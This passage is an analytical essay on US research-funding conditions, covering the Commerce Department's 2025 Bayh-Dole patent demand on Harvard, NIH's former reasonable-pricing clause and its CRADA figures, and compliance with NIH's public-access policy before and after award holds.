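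Lutnick gave Harvard until September 5 to list every patent that had come from federal grants. *Trump Administration To Investigate Harvard's Patents* (Patel and Yoon) reports that he also wanted the date of each disclosure, the current use of each patent and the full license terms. According to CBS News' *Trump administration threatens to take Harvard's patents*, he also asked for the licensees' names and any promises to manufacture in the United States. This was a lot to compile in four weeks. *Data shows Harvard-led breakthroughs fueling private innovation* (Ritti, 2025) puts Harvard's portfolio at more than 1,800 active patent families (groups of patents on the same invention, often in different countries), containing 23,800 individual patents. Only some of these would have come from federally funded work.

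The letter threatened two remedies, which MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause* matches to separate sections of the Act. The department would use its march-in power to begin granting licenses to other parties, and it would take title wherever Harvard had failed to disclose an invention or elect title on time. Harvard could lose title only for the first alleged breach. The other two, over manufacturing and use, are grounds for a march-in.

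A Harvard spokesperson called the letter "yet another retaliatory effort" against the university for defending its rights, and told CBS News that Harvard was fully committed to complying with the Act. The administration had already frozen billions of dollars of Harvard's research funding over the university's handling of campus antisemitism, and Harvard had sued. Patel and Yoon say the letter was the first time the White House used patents as leverage in its campaign against universities.

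There is no public sign that the department went further. *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?*, an undated commentary by the law firm Tarter Krinsky & Drogin, found no public update on the demand since the letter. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Weathers a Year of Turmoil* (2026), a guide to the federal actions against the university, does not include the patent review. No forced license or transfer of title had come to light by early December 2026. The department may have dropped the matter or may still be reviewing Harvard's answers in private.

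The dispute over grants has moved faster than the patent review. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026), District Judge Allison Burroughs ruled in September 2025 that the funding freeze was unconstitutional retaliation for Harvard's refusal of the government's demands. The government has appealed. The ruling did not concern patents, but a court judging the motive for the patent review would probably hear about it.

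### The case that this was ordinary enforcement

Harvard accepted these duties each time it took a federal grant. The clause sets out the deadlines and the possible loss of title, and no university has to take the money. "Taxpayers deserve the benefit of the bargain," Lutnick wrote when he posted the letter. The Standard's *Harvard patents targeted by Trump administration* reports him as saying that Harvard had a critical responsibility to use its federally funded inventions for the greatest benefit of the American people.

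The history of poor reporting strengthens this argument. Agencies told GAO in 2009 that they made no ongoing effort to look for grounds to march in, and nobody can find late disclosures without asking for dates. A government that wanted to know how well universities comply would have to ask for much of what Lutnick requested. Power Line's *Trump Ups the Pressure on Harvard* (2025), a post on a conservative blog, defended the letter as a use of tools the law provides, though its writer admitted to having no idea whether Harvard had broken the rules.

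Long disuse does not repeal a power, either. The law firm MBHB suggests that if the government took Harvard's patents, the university might sue under the Constitution's Takings Clause, which requires compensation for private property taken for public use. The Supreme Court has never clearly decided whether the clause protects patents. If it does, the government could have to pay full market value for taking title outright. If the government instead forced Harvard to license the patents, a court would weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. MBHB thinks all three would seem to favor Harvard, partly because the government had never used either power and universities had built their licensing around that.

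That argument is weaker for loss of title than MBHB acknowledges. The firm calls the letter the first meaningful use of either power since 1980, but the Army had taken Campbell's patent more than twenty years before the letter, and a court had approved. Harvard could fairly say that it never expected a march-in, but it would be harder to claim that nobody enforces the disclosure deadline. The government's best reply, as MBHB recognizes, is that a recipient who agreed to forfeit late-reported inventions has lost them under a contract, not through a taking.

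### The case that it was pressure

Critics answer that the department did not act like an agency enforcing a contract. Tarter Krinsky & Drogin write that Lutnick did not follow the required march-in procedure, which starts with an attempt to settle the matter informally. They also find it paradoxical that he declared Harvard in breach while asking it for the information needed to tell whether it had breached.

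The letter fits the procedure poorly even on a more generous reading, in which its request for a response from Harvard makes it the opening step. It gave Harvard 28 days, while the regulation allows 30 for a reply to the first letter. Patel and Yoon note that it identified no specific patent. Without one, Harvard could not explain what it had done to develop the invention, and nobody could tell which company might want the license.

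Commerce may also have been the wrong department because, as GAO notes, the funding agency holds the march-in power. Commerce's NIST writes the government-wide rules, but that does not give Commerce march-in rights over inventions that NIH or the Defense Department funded. Commerce would have needed those agencies to act, or would have had to limit itself to inventions from its own grants. The same problem arises with title, because the standard clause directs the recipient to convey it to the funding agency.

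The government already had much of the information. Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited*, a law firm's newsletter, notes that universities report many of these details through iEdison, the government's online system for invention reports, and suggests that the letter may have been largely symbolic. An official looking for late disclosures could have started there and then asked Harvard about the doubtful cases. iEdison would not have settled every question, though, because the university holds the inventors' original reports.

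Both supporters and opponents of using march-in rights to control prices were skeptical of the letter. Justin Mendoza of Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, who wants the government to march in on overpriced drugs, told Higher Ed Dive that the letter was not specific and looked like an abuse of the Act. Karen Kerrigan, a small-business advocate who opposes using march-in to control prices, said that the government should march in if a university is violating the law, "but we haven't seen that." Lisa Ouellette, a Stanford law professor, saw a clear political motive and no legal theory. She doubted that it would work even as a punishment, because many universities make no money on their patents.

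Lutnick's later remarks make the compliance explanation harder to accept. According to Tarter Krinsky & Drogin, he said in a September 2025 interview that he would start with a few universities and then require universities generally to give the government half of their revenue from federally funded patents. The American Institute of Physics reported in October that he planned to write to the University of California. Bayh-Dole lets universities keep their royalties, so a demand for half would be a new condition, and universities could not meet it by reporting inventions on time.

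On the public evidence, the critics have the better argument. The department was entitled to care about compliance, and a request for dates and license terms could have been a sensible start to an audit. But it announced the penalties before it had identified any late reports, and it chose a university that the administration was already trying to punish for other reasons. Even if the action was a pretext, Harvard may still have filed some reports late.

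### Why patchy enforcement creates leverage

An official looking for a reason to act can use strict duties that nobody normally checks. Suppose a university has 500 subject inventions and a 1% chance of missing the disclosure deadline on each one, independently of the others. That would be an excellent record, but the university would still be late with five inventions on average, and the chance that it was never late would be 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. Anyone who searched its files could expect to find a breach. After *Campbell Plastics*, the government need not show that the breach did any harm, and since 2018 it has not needed to act quickly.

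The choice of whom to investigate is a bigger fault here than the penalty. The Bayh-Dole Coalition (2025), which defends the Act, accepted that the government has a duty to ensure compliance but asked it to follow the law's requirements and treat universities evenly. An agency could do that by auditing recipients at random, or by auditing every recipient above a certain size, and by publishing in advance how late a report must be before a university loses title to an invention. Random audits would also provide a compliance rate for recipients in general, which decades of scattered findings have not done.

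Procedural requirements offer universities some protection in the meantime. In the appeal over Harvard's grants, Judge Sandra Lynch told the government's lawyer that there had been no findings and no investigation behind its claim of indifference to antisemitism. Law360's *Judge Tosses DOJ's Harvard Admissions Data Suit For Now* reports that another judge dismissed a suit for Harvard's admissions records because the government had not taken certain required steps before suing. Neither case involved Bayh-Dole, but they suggest that a march-in begun without the required notice would be hard to defend in court, although courts can do much less about a threat that the government neither carries out nor withdraws.

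Such a threat may still change what universities do. Tarter Krinsky & Drogin responded to the letter by advising universities to audit their invention records before the government asked, and if many did, reporting may have improved. But the threat could also discourage licensing. Brian O'Shaughnessy, the Bayh-Dole Coalition's board chair, told Higher Ed Dive that seizing Harvard's patents would make it riskier for companies to license any university technology that had received federal support. Even a company that has confirmed a university met its deadlines cannot know whether the university will fall out with a future administration.

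## The pricing clause that NIH adopted in 1989 and dropped in 1995

Long before the Harvard dispute, NIH acted on the worry that conditions scare companies away from government-funded inventions. From 1989 to 1995 it attached a reasonable-pricing clause to the exclusive licenses it offered on inventions from its own laboratories. It then dropped the clause, saying the requirement had driven partners away. Over the next few years the number of research agreements NIH signed rose almost fourfold, and opponents of price conditions still cite that rise. But most of the rise came from a new type of agreement, and the evidence that the clause deterred companies is weaker than NIH suggested.

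### How the clause worked

NIH funds universities and also runs its own laboratories. The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 lets federal laboratories work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements, or CRADAs. The company may contribute money, staff, services and equipment, and the laboratory may contribute all of these except money. In return, the company can negotiate a license, possibly exclusive, to whatever the government's scientists invent during the project, without competing against other applicants.

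The clause grew out of anger over the price of AZT, the first drug found to inhibit HIV. Burroughs Wellcome launched it in 1987 at $8,000 to $10,000 per patient per year, although scientists at the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, had helped develop it. NIH had neither a CRADA nor an exclusive license with the company, so it had no such contract in which to address the price. In 1989 the Public Health Service, NIH's parent organization, added a clause to its model agreements that called for a "reasonable relationship" between a product's price, the public investment in it, and the health and safety needs of the public.

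The clause imposed a mild duty on companies. A CRADA only notified the company that any exclusive license would contain a pricing clause. Under the license, the government could ask for confidential documents showing that the relationship was reasonable. The same paragraph protected the company's right to a reasonable profit and denied the government any power to set prices. It did not define a reasonable relationship or provide a penalty for a company that failed to show one.

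BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, reported in 1994 that NIH had never enforced the clause. NIH had little occasion to, because the clause applied to exclusive licenses, and none of the six products that had come from cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) by April 1995 was under one. Those products included the cancer drug Taxol and a hepatitis A vaccine. The clause also covered exclusive licenses to inventions that NIH had made without a partner.

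### What the companies objected to

NIH held two public meetings on the clause in 1994. The July panel consisted of industry executives, government scientists and administrators, and the September panel added consumer and patient groups. According to the panels' reports, which NIH (1994) published that December, about ten firms were unwilling to sign agreements that contained the clause. Their main complaint was that they could not tell when or how the government might intervene in a price they would not set for years. They also argued that NIH's contribution to early research was often small compared with the cost of bringing a drug to market, and that the public already got a return through royalties and new treatments.

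Consumer representatives replied that new treatments are no use to patients who cannot get them. Some suspected that companies were fighting the clause, which NIH had never enforced, because it might force them to disclose their financial records.

Two case studies that NIH prepared for the July panel, using invented names, illustrate when a company might refuse to sign. In one, a government laboratory with promising vaccine research negotiated with four companies. All four objected to the clause, but three signed. The fourth, a small firm dependent on venture capital, could not convince its investors that the government would not interfere with the vaccine's price. In the other, a company had already developed a painkiller, and NIH scientists offered to run human studies costing about $80,000. The company refused the clause. It feared that a lower price for one use of the drug would reduce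 the price for every other use, and it believed that a university or commercial laboratory could run the studies faster.

The cases differed in what NIH had to offer. The vaccine companies needed an invention that NIH owned, while the painkiller company could easily do without NIH. If these cases are typical, a condition deters companies most where the government contributes least, so a single clause for every agreement will be too strict for some partners and needlessly weak for others.

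### From "no proof" to removal

The September panel found that the number of new CRADAs had not declined since 1990. It concluded that there was "as yet no proof" that the clause impeded cooperation, but that many people believed it did and NIH should respond. The panel had also heard from NIH scientists who were struggling to reach agreements. One could not get a company's experimental compound for his research on epilepsy drugs. The panel was not sure the clause was to blame, because the company said it was concerned with securing rights to anything NIH might discover with its compound.

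Nobody on the panel defended the clause as it stood. The most popular options were to clarify it, to drop it from some kinds of agreement, or to replace it with an "accessibility plan" in which the company would explain how patients would get the product.

Harold Varmus, the NIH director, went further and removed the clause on April 11, 1995. In NIH's announcement, he said that it had "driven industry away from potentially beneficial scientific collaborations" without benefiting the public. He added that enforcing it would distract NIH from research, and that "one has to have a product to price" before worrying about the price. The announcement cited reports from scientists and the opposition of two trade associations, but it did not estimate how many collaborations NIH had lost. Industry welcomed the decision, and the law firm that had negotiated the Taxol CRADA blamed the clause for deterring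 important work on cancer and AIDS (The Cancer Letter, 1995).

### The number of agreements before and after

The figures below come from NIH's *Technology Transfer Statistics* and cover federal fiscal years, which start in October. The clause therefore applied for about half of fiscal year 1995.

| Fiscal year | Standard CRADAs | Materials CRADAs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 20 | – | 20 |
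| 1989 | 42 | – | 42 |
| 1990 | 32 | – | 32 |
| 1991 | 26 | – | 26 |
| 1992 | 30 | – | 30 |
| 1993 | 41 | – | 41 |
| 1994 | 31 | – | 31 |
| 1995 | 32 | – | 32 |
| 1996 | 44 | 43 | 87 |
| 1997 | 32 | 121 | 153 |
| 1998 | 43 | 106 | 149 |
| 1999 | 48 | 78 | 126 |
| 2000 | 34 | 75 | 109 |

Those who think the clause did serious damage rely on the total number of agreements. Conservatives for Property Rights, an advocacy group, told the government in 2021 that agreements had fallen from 42 in 1989 to an average of 32 over the next six years, then rose to 87 and 153. IPWatchdog's *Trump Administration Adopts Innovation-Killing Biden NIH Licensing Guidelines* (2025) describes partnerships as having "cratered" under the clause.

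Love (2021), of the advocacy group KEI, objects in *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH* that this comparison mixes two kinds of agreement. NIH first issued materials CRADAs in 1996. Love regards them as largely a new name for the materials transfer agreements under which laboratories already exchanged compounds and samples. In 1997, the year with the highest total in the table, NIH signed 32 standard CRADAs, the same number as in 1995.

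Love's choice of 1997 suits the argument, because that year had the lowest count of the five after NIH removed the clause. Averages are a fairer comparison. NIH signed 32 standard CRADAs a year from 1990 to 1994 and about 40 a year from 1996 to 2000, an increase of a quarter, while the totals that include materials CRADAs nearly quadrupled. Even the smaller increase may be partly chance, because the yearly counts overlap, ranging from 26 to 41 in the earlier period and from 32 to 48 in the later one. The average fell back to about 33 from 2003 to 2008, although the pricing clause was no longer in force.

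The fall after 1989 is no better evidence. The program was new and had grown from one agreement in 1985 to 42 in 1989, so it may have been leveling off anyway. The count was also back up to 41 by 1993, while the clause was still in force.

Still, Love is too quick to dismiss the materials CRADAs. NIH complained in 1995 that its scientists could not get research materials from companies, even outside a CRADA. If companies began to share compounds they had previously withheld, some of the new agreements were real gains. Checking this would require the number of materials transfer agreements NIH signed before and after 1995, which the series leaves out. NIH also introduced the new type of agreement within 18 months of removing the clause, so one cannot use the totals to separate the effects of the two changes.

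The biotechnology market and NIH's budget were also changing. *Reasonable pricing clauses* (2023), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law center at Harvard, notes that an index of biotechnology shares rose by 374% from 1995 to 2000. Another index, which Love uses, lost half its value between the end of 1992 and the end of 1994. The clause's last years therefore coincided with a slump, and companies had more money for joint research in the boom that followed its removal. NIH's average annual budget rose from $9.2 billion in 1990 to 1994 to $14.4 billion in 1996 to 2000, so the number of standard CRADAs per billion dollars fell from 3.5 to 2.8. That ratio is only a rough guide, because most of NIH's budget goes to outside institutions rather than to the laboratories that sign CRADAs.

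NIH reports its licenses together with those of its sister agencies. The combined total for licenses of all kinds rose from 43 in 1990 to 160 in 1995, so companies were not avoiding government laboratories in general. But the pricing clause applied only to exclusive licenses, which the figures do not count separately until 2017.

The data show that the number of CRADAs did not collapse under the clause, but they do not support the claim that removing it quadrupled collaboration. They are consistent with a loss of several standard agreements a year or with no loss. They cannot show whether any missing partners mattered, because a count of signed agreements gives a potential AIDS drug the same weight as a minor laboratory study and omits companies that never approached NIH. A comparison with federal laboratories that had no pricing clause would be more informative, as would a record of the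 negotiations that failed because of NIH's clause.

The best evidence that the clause deterred companies is therefore the testimony. Companies had an interest in exaggerating, but NIH's own scientists, who did not stand to gain from higher prices, also reported losing partners over the clause, so it probably did drive some away. Whether lower prices would have made up for the lost partnerships is unknown, because NIH never used the clause to question a price.

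### Access plans since 2025

NIH has since adopted a somewhat different version of the accessibility plan that the 1994 panel discussed. The Petrie-Flom Center's *NIH's Access Planning Policy for Patent Licenses* (2025), by the law professor Jorge Contreras, traces the idea's revival to public concern over the prices of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. NIH published a draft in May 2024 and a final policy on January 10, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Trump administration kept the policy, which dismayed some opponents. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) postponed the start to October 1, and in July NIH reissued the policy with minor revisions, removing references to executive orders that the new administration had rescinded.

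Under the version that NIH (2025) reissued, a company that wants to commercialize a drug, vaccine or medical device using a patent wholly owned by the government must submit an access plan with its license application. The plan must cover affordability, availability, acceptability and sustainability, as far as "commercially reasonable" terms allow. Once NIH approves the plan, it becomes part of the license. The company might promise, for example, to charge Americans no more than patients in other developed countries, but NIH does not require that or any other particular step.

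The policy lets the company propose its own commitments and ask to change them later, which makes it looser than the 1989 clause. But it is stricter in other respects, because it covers non-exclusive licenses as well as exclusive ones and specifies penalties. NIH can narrow or terminate the license, end its exclusivity, or charge an additional royalty. According to NIH's *FAQs*, the agency will first try to agree on a correction, and it may waive the requirement in exceptional cases, such as a drug for a very small market.

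Contreras doubts that the commitments will be demanding. In the second part of his article for the Petrie-Flom Center, he says that licensing officers have no objective standard for judging a plan and little incentive to resist a company that pushes back. He cites an earlier NIH program on cancer data, where few of the researchers' data-sharing plans met the requirements but the National Cancer Institute approved and funded them anyway. Lawyers can also weaken a promise when they turn it into a contract. The government's agreement with Regeneron over a COVID-19 antibody contained a widely praised clause on US prices, but the clause had so many exceptions that it was practically useless. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether the access plans are any better, because a company need not provide a public version until three months after its product wins approval, which could be many years after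 the company signs the license.

IPWatchdog's article predicts that the access-planning requirement will make most companies walk away. UAEM's *NIH Access Planning Goes Into Effect*, from a group that helped to develop the idea, reports that at least five US research universities have adopted similar plans and that their licensing directors saw no resistance from industry. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because companies are unlikely to resist a plan that requires little of them. Many commenters on NIH's draft, including supporters, accepted that the requirement could deter some licensees.

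NIH's published figures cannot settle the matter yet, because they end with fiscal year 2025, which ended the day before the policy took effect. Its commercial patent licenses were already declining before the draft appeared, from 69 in fiscal year 2020 to 37 in 2023, and then fell to 25 in 2025. If the next figures are lower still, opponents will probably blame the access plans, but they will need to show that the number fell by more than the existing trend would predict, which will be difficult with so few licenses a year.

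The policy's reach is also small, because it does not apply to the inventions that universities make with NIH grants, and universities signed more than 9,500 licenses and options in 2024. Wider conditions are under discussion. A House bill, H.R. 10094, the Affordable Pricing for Taxpayer-Funded Prescription Drugs Act of 2026, would bring back a reasonable pricing obligation with a provision for waivers, according to KEI (2026). DNDi's *Implementing Article 9.5 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) describes a treaty provision, adopted in May 2025, that requires governments to develop policies on including access terms in their research funding for pandemic products, and on publishing those terms. The suggested terms include affordable pricing, but each government may choose its own.

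## Public access to papers: compliance before and after NIH withheld money

NIH has much better figures on compliance with another of its conditions, that the public can read the papers it funds for free. NIH began requesting this in 2005, it became a legal requirement in 2008, and in 2013 NIH began delaying researchers' next payments until they complied. Reported compliance rose each time, but most of the rise came before NIH withheld any money.

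When a journal accepts an NIH-funded paper, the author or the journal must send the final peer-reviewed manuscript to PubMed Central, NIH's free online archive. This took authors about 10 minutes, according to NIH (2009). Until 2025, the archive could delay releasing the paper for up to 12 months after publication, which protected journals' subscription income.

### From a request to a legal duty

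NIH began asking for manuscripts in May 2005. By the end of that year authors had deposited 1,636 of the 43,000 articles the policy covered, or 3.8%, according to Open Access News' *NIH report to Congress* (2006). This is the source of the 4% often quoted for the voluntary policy, for example in *Is the NIH Mandate Working?* (Albanese, 2008). NIH later gave a rate of 19% for the whole voluntary period, which ran to December 2007.

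The two figures differ mainly because they count different deposits. *Open access*, an article giving a commercial publisher's view, points out that the lower figure leaves out 5,400 articles in journals that deposit their contents automatically. Adding those brings the 2005 rate to about 16%. NIH's 19% counts papers "from all sources" and covers two more years. Zerhouni (2008) gave a third figure in *The Public Access Policy of the National Institutes of Health*, his testimony to Congress as NIH director. He said that the voluntary policy had made 14,397 of 189,000 articles public, just under 8%. He probably left out the automatic deposits too, in which case the rate at which authors deposited papers themselves had doubled but was still low.

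NIH told Congress that lack of awareness did not seem to be the main reason for low compliance. In a survey cited in *Open access*, 85% of NIH-funded authors had heard of the policy, though only 18% knew much about it. Twenty percent said they meant to submit a paper but had not got around to it. Authors could be expected to put off a ten-minute task that had no deadline.

In December 2007, Congress made deposit compulsory for papers that journals accepted on or after April 7, 2008. Authors began to respond before the requirement took effect. Albanese reports that monthly submissions reached a record 1,255 in January 2008 and rose to 2,765 in April, compared with 1,198 in April 2007.

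| Date | NIH's policy | Reported share of papers deposited |
|---|---|---|
| May to December 2005 | Request | 3.8% (authors' own deposits only) |
| May 2005 to December 2007 | Request | 19% |
| April to August 2008 | Legal duty | 56% |
| End of 2008 | Legal duty | 49% |
| End of 2009 | Legal duty | 70% |
| 2012 | Legal duty | 75% |
| April 2014 | Legal duty, with payments delayed | 82% |

The figures for 2009 and 2012, and the lower one for 2008, come from the journalist Poynder's email interview with NIH. It is unclear why the two rates for 2008 differ. Both are estimates, because NIH did not know exactly how many papers its grants produced and used a target of about 80,000 a year. Still, either rate is far above 19%. *Examining the Impact of the National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy*, a study of citation rates, gives some outside support for the later figures. It found 72.4%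 of its sample of NIH-funded articles from 2009 in the archive.

NIH had not yet begun withholding money when these gains came, but it was already enforcing the policy in other ways. From May 2008, anyone who cited a covered paper of their own in an application or report to NIH had to include its archive number, so a scientist who hoped for another grant had good reason to deposit. NIH's institutes also sent letters to researchers they found were not complying. The rise to 75% therefore shows what a legal duty can achieve with routine checks and reminders, and it might have been much smaller without them.

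### How NIH holds an award

In November 2012 NIH announced that it would stop processing a grant's continuation award, its next yearly instalment, if papers from the grant were missing from the archive. The rule applied to awards starting on or after July 1, 2013. NIH's *Upcoming Changes to Public Access Policy Reporting Requirements* (2012) sets out most of the procedure:

1. The lead researcher links each paper to the number of the grant that supported it, using My NCBI, an online bibliography connected to NIH's grants system.
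2. The author or the journal deposits the manuscript, and the archive gives it a PubMed Central identifier, or PMCID.
3. The annual progress report draws its list of publications from My NCBI. The lead researcher ticks the papers that came from the grant, including any that only colleagues wrote.
4. If a paper on the list does not comply, the system automatically emails the recipient and asks for a reply by a date two weeks before the next budget year starts.
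5. NIH holds the award until the recipient sends evidence of compliance or a satisfactory explanation, for instance that the sole author died before finishing the deposit.
6. NIH then processes the award.

A paper without a PMCID counts as provisionally compliant for up to three months after publication, according to Florida State University's library guide *NIH Public Access*.

The penalty fits the breach unusually well. A computer can detect a missing identifier, so officials rarely have to judge whether anyone broke the rule. The researcher can usually correct the problem quickly and receive the full award. Campbell Plastics, by contrast, could do nothing to recover its patent once the Army had taken it.

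But the hold has gaps. It depends on a list that the researcher supplies, so someone could avoid a delay by leaving a paper out. This would be a poor strategy, because researchers certify that their reports are complete, and NIH does not credit a grant with papers missing from the list. A grant in its last year is a bigger problem because NIH has no further instalment to hold. A paper published after the money has run out cannot trigger a delay, although its authors will still need the identifier to cite it in a new application.

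### Universities and libraries do the checking

NIH makes most grants to institutions, so a late award is a problem for the university as well as the scientist. In January 2013, six months before the hold began, NIH gave universities a website to check for compliance problems in advance. NIH's *Public Access Compliance Monitor* (2013) describes the site, which lists every article for which NIH believes an institution is responsible. It shows whether each article complies, which grants and lead researchers are associated with it, and how far any deposit has progressed. The university decides which of its staff can see the list. The site is for information only, and NIH does not use it to decide whether an award complies.

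University libraries had been doing some of this work since 2008. In comments to NIH that year, institutions described librarians who taught faculty about the policy, interpreted publishing agreements and submitted manuscripts for them. Research offices ran seminars and sent memos. The 2013 changes added a list of missing papers and a financial reason for scientists to respond to librarians.

This was a good bargain for NIH, which had estimated in 2006 that handling submissions and running the policy would cost it $3.5 million a year if every author complied. That estimate covered only NIH's own costs, and universities did most of the work of tracing missing papers to their authors. A university with a large library could absorb that work more easily than a small institute with a handful of grants.

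### The surge in 2013

*NIH Sees Surge in Open-Access Manuscripts* (Price, 2013) reports that authors approved more than 10,000 manuscripts for the archive in May 2013, compared with an average of 5,100 a month in 2011 and 2012. NIH had not yet started withholding money, so researchers and universities were reacting to the announcement that it would.

The surge included a large backlog. If NIH's researchers published about 80,000 papers a year, or fewer than 7,000 a month, many of the manuscripts approved in May must have been for older papers. Some of the increase lasted. *Public Funding and Open Access to Research*, a review of Canadian research on multiple sclerosis, reports that monthly submissions averaged 5,158 in 2012, 7,931 in 2013 and 7,057 in 2014.

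Compliance rose much less than submissions did. Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don't comply with open-access policy* (2014), which summarizes a report in *Nature*, says compliance rose from 75% to 82%. If 80,000 papers a year is the right estimate, that is about 5,600 more compliant papers a year, whereas authors submitted almost 23,000 more manuscripts in 2014 than in 2012. Continued work on the backlog and growth in the number of papers could each explain much of the difference. Judging the hold by submissions alone would therefore greatly overstate its effect. The rise in compliance was still not trivial, because the share of papers missing from the archive fell by more than a quarter.

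NIH told Poynder in 2012 that it collected no statistics on enforcement, and Physics Today reports that in 2014 NIH still had no count of the awards it had delayed. Nobody can therefore say how many awards NIH held, how long the delays lasted, or whether they fell mostly on small institutions. The lack of records is strange, given that an automated system sends the warnings. It also means that we can compare compliance before and after NIH began holding awards, but can't calculate an enforcement rate.

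### Wellcome and other funders

The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, is the closest comparison because it began to withhold money at about the same time as NIH. Since 2006 it had required papers to be open access within six months of publication, but only 55% complied in March 2012. That June it announced that it would withhold the final payment on a grant, typically 10% of the total, for noncompliance, according to Bio-IT World's *Wellcome Trust Gets Tough With Grantees Who Spurn Open Access* (2012). Chemistry World's *UK charitable foundation will cut the grants of scientists* adds that Wellcome would refuse new grants and renewals to researchers in breach, and would ignore papers that were not open access when judging an applicant's track record.

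Wellcome withheld 63 payments in the year to April 2014, by which time compliance had reached 69%. The share of papers in breach fell by about 30% in two years, which is close to NIH's result. This makes it more plausible that withholding money works, but Wellcome introduced several penalties together, and without its rates for earlier years we cannot tell whether compliance was already rising.

Some of the remaining breaches were not the researchers' fault. Many Wellcome-funded authors complied by paying the journal to make the article free and deposit it. Information Today's *Wellcome Trust warns publishers over OA failings* describes an analysis of 2014–15 papers which found that Wellcome and five other funders had paid more than £765,000 for almost 400 articles that never appeared in the archive. Withholding a scientist's grant payment in such a case punishes the wrong party, although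 it gives the scientist a reason to complain to the publisher.

The widest comparison of funders is Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto's *Do authors comply when funders enforce open access to research?* (*Nature*, 2018). They identified about 1.3 million papers, published over nine years, that came under the open-access rules of 12 funders in North America and Europe, and determined how many were free to read. According to The Publication Plan's *Do authors comply with funder-mandated open access policies?* (2018), a paper counted as free if there was a copy in a repository or on the journal's own website, and about half of the free papers were available both ways.

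Nearly two-thirds of the papers were free to read, but the rate varied widely by funder. Winter's *Compliance with Open Access Policy in Canada* gives about 90% for NIH and Wellcome and 23% for Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. Larivière and Sugimoto found that the rate depended more on the funder than on the discipline, which they attributed to enforcement, deadlines and infrastructure. NIH and Wellcome both ran archives, expected authors to deposit papers around the time of publication, and asked that final reports include links to the free copies.

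Providing an archive achieved little by itself. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), Canada's main funder of medical research, had its own version of PubMed Central. Winter reports that the archive received only 4% of the studies CIHR funded, and it closed in 2018. *Top health research funders' guidance on selecting journals for funded research* reports that 55% of CIHR-funded papers were free to read by any route in 2016.

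Larivière and Sugimoto called their own data "fraught in idiosyncrasies". They measured whether a paper was free to read, not whether its author had met the funder's condition. A paper in a free journal counted as a success even if its author had ignored the policy, and a paper still within a permitted delay counted as a failure. Wellcome's 69% in 2014 and 90% in 2016 therefore can't be read as a gain of 21 points. The study also compared funders without isolating the effect of a penalty. The two funders that withheld money also had well-used archives, and a sample of 12 funders is too small to show which feature mattered most.

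CIHR's later experience is suggestive but no more conclusive. A study of compliance with its mandate (*Do authors of research funded by the Canadian Institutes of Health Research...*) found that a smaller share of papers was open in 2017 than in 2014, although the decline was not significant when the study compared 2014–2015 with 2016–2017. The study suggested a change in CIHR's policy as one cause, and recommended that CIHR go back to requiring immediate deposit and try withholding funds.

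### Did withholding money cause the rise?

Compliance at NIH was already rising by roughly two points a year before 2013, with a gain of about five points between the end of 2009 and Poynder's interview in 2012. At that pace it would have reached about 79% by April 2014 without any hold, so the hold would account for three points of the seven-point rise to 82%. If compliance would otherwise have stopped rising, the hold could account for all seven. Its full effect may have been larger, because the 82% was measured only nine months after the hold began, when some grants had not yet come up for their first instalment under the new rule.

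The surge in May 2013 was in manuscripts that authors had approved. Even when a publisher submits a manuscript, NIH asks the author for permission before posting it, so an increase in deposits by journals is a poor explanation for the surge. The threat of a delay probably prompted many authors to finish deposits that had stalled. Journals did contribute a great deal to the overall level. In a comment on Poynder's article, Alicia Wise of the publisher Elsevier estimated that more than 60% of manuscripts in the archive came from journals that deposit on authors' behalf. Publishers told NIH that they did this because the archive made their articles more visible, authors valued the service, or they wanted to control which version appeared.

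Better software is much harder to rule out as a cause of the increase in compliance. NIH improved My NCBI in 2012 and released the compliance monitor in January 2013, around the time it threatened to withhold money. NIH had been simplifying the deposit system since 2008 while growth in compliance slowed, which suggests that convenience alone had limited effect. However, the earlier tools had not given universities a complete list of their missing papers. NIH could have separated the effects of the software and the threat by giving some universities the monitor a year before the hold applied to them, but it introduced both everywhere.

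Habit may help explain why compliance lasted, but it does not explain the sudden change. *Publishing habits and perceptions of open access publishing and public access* reports interviews with nine clinical and research fellows who had published NIH-funded papers. Seven had deposited manuscripts in the archive through NIH's submission system, and several described the policy as "second nature" because it had existed throughout their careers. Medical researchers had no such habit in 2005, when few deposited anything, and Canadian health researchers complied much less than American ones in 2016.

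The 2008 legal duty and the rule about archive numbers explain most of the long rise in compliance from 19%. NIH's announcement that it would withhold money very probably caused the 2013 surge, and the withholding and the new tools together raised compliance by perhaps three to seven percentage points in the first year. That gain is modest, but NIH was trying to reach the quarter of papers that still did not comply after five years of requirements and reminders.

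### Immediate access since July 2025

In August 2022 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy told agencies to end the 12-month delay. NIH planned to do so in December 2025 but moved the date up to July 1, 2025. Authors must still submit a manuscript when a journal accepts it, but the archive now releases the paper on the day it is published, as Becker Medical Library's *NIH Public Access Policy for Publications* explains. The rule covers manuscripts accepted on or after that date. The University of Utah tells its researchers that a paper is exempt if the grant behind it closed before July 1, 2025.

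Researchers may have to pay to meet the new duty, as well as spend ten minutes on it. Almost all the commercial publishers that GAO interviewed for a May 2026 report said that, without the delay, they would offer federally funded authors only paid publishing options. In 2024 the average charge was about $3,025 in fully open journals and $4,072 in journals that also sell subscriptions. An NIH official told GAO that authors could instead look for a journal that allows deposit at no added cost. In 2009, NIH described the risk that publishers would prevent authors from complying as hypothetical, but it is now a practical problem for anyone whose preferred journal insists on a fee.

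Twenter (2026) reports one estimate of the total cost in *NIH open-access rule could cost researchers $104M a year, analysis finds*. Ryus and Melnick (2026), in *The NIH 2025 Public Access Policy*, warn that publication charges may determine who can afford to publish. Researchers can pay reasonable charges from their grants, but NIH has considered limits, including a cap of $2,000 per paper and a ban on using grant money for publication costs. Under a strict cap, NIH might hold a scientist's next award over a missing paper while refusing to cover the fee the journal charges to release it.

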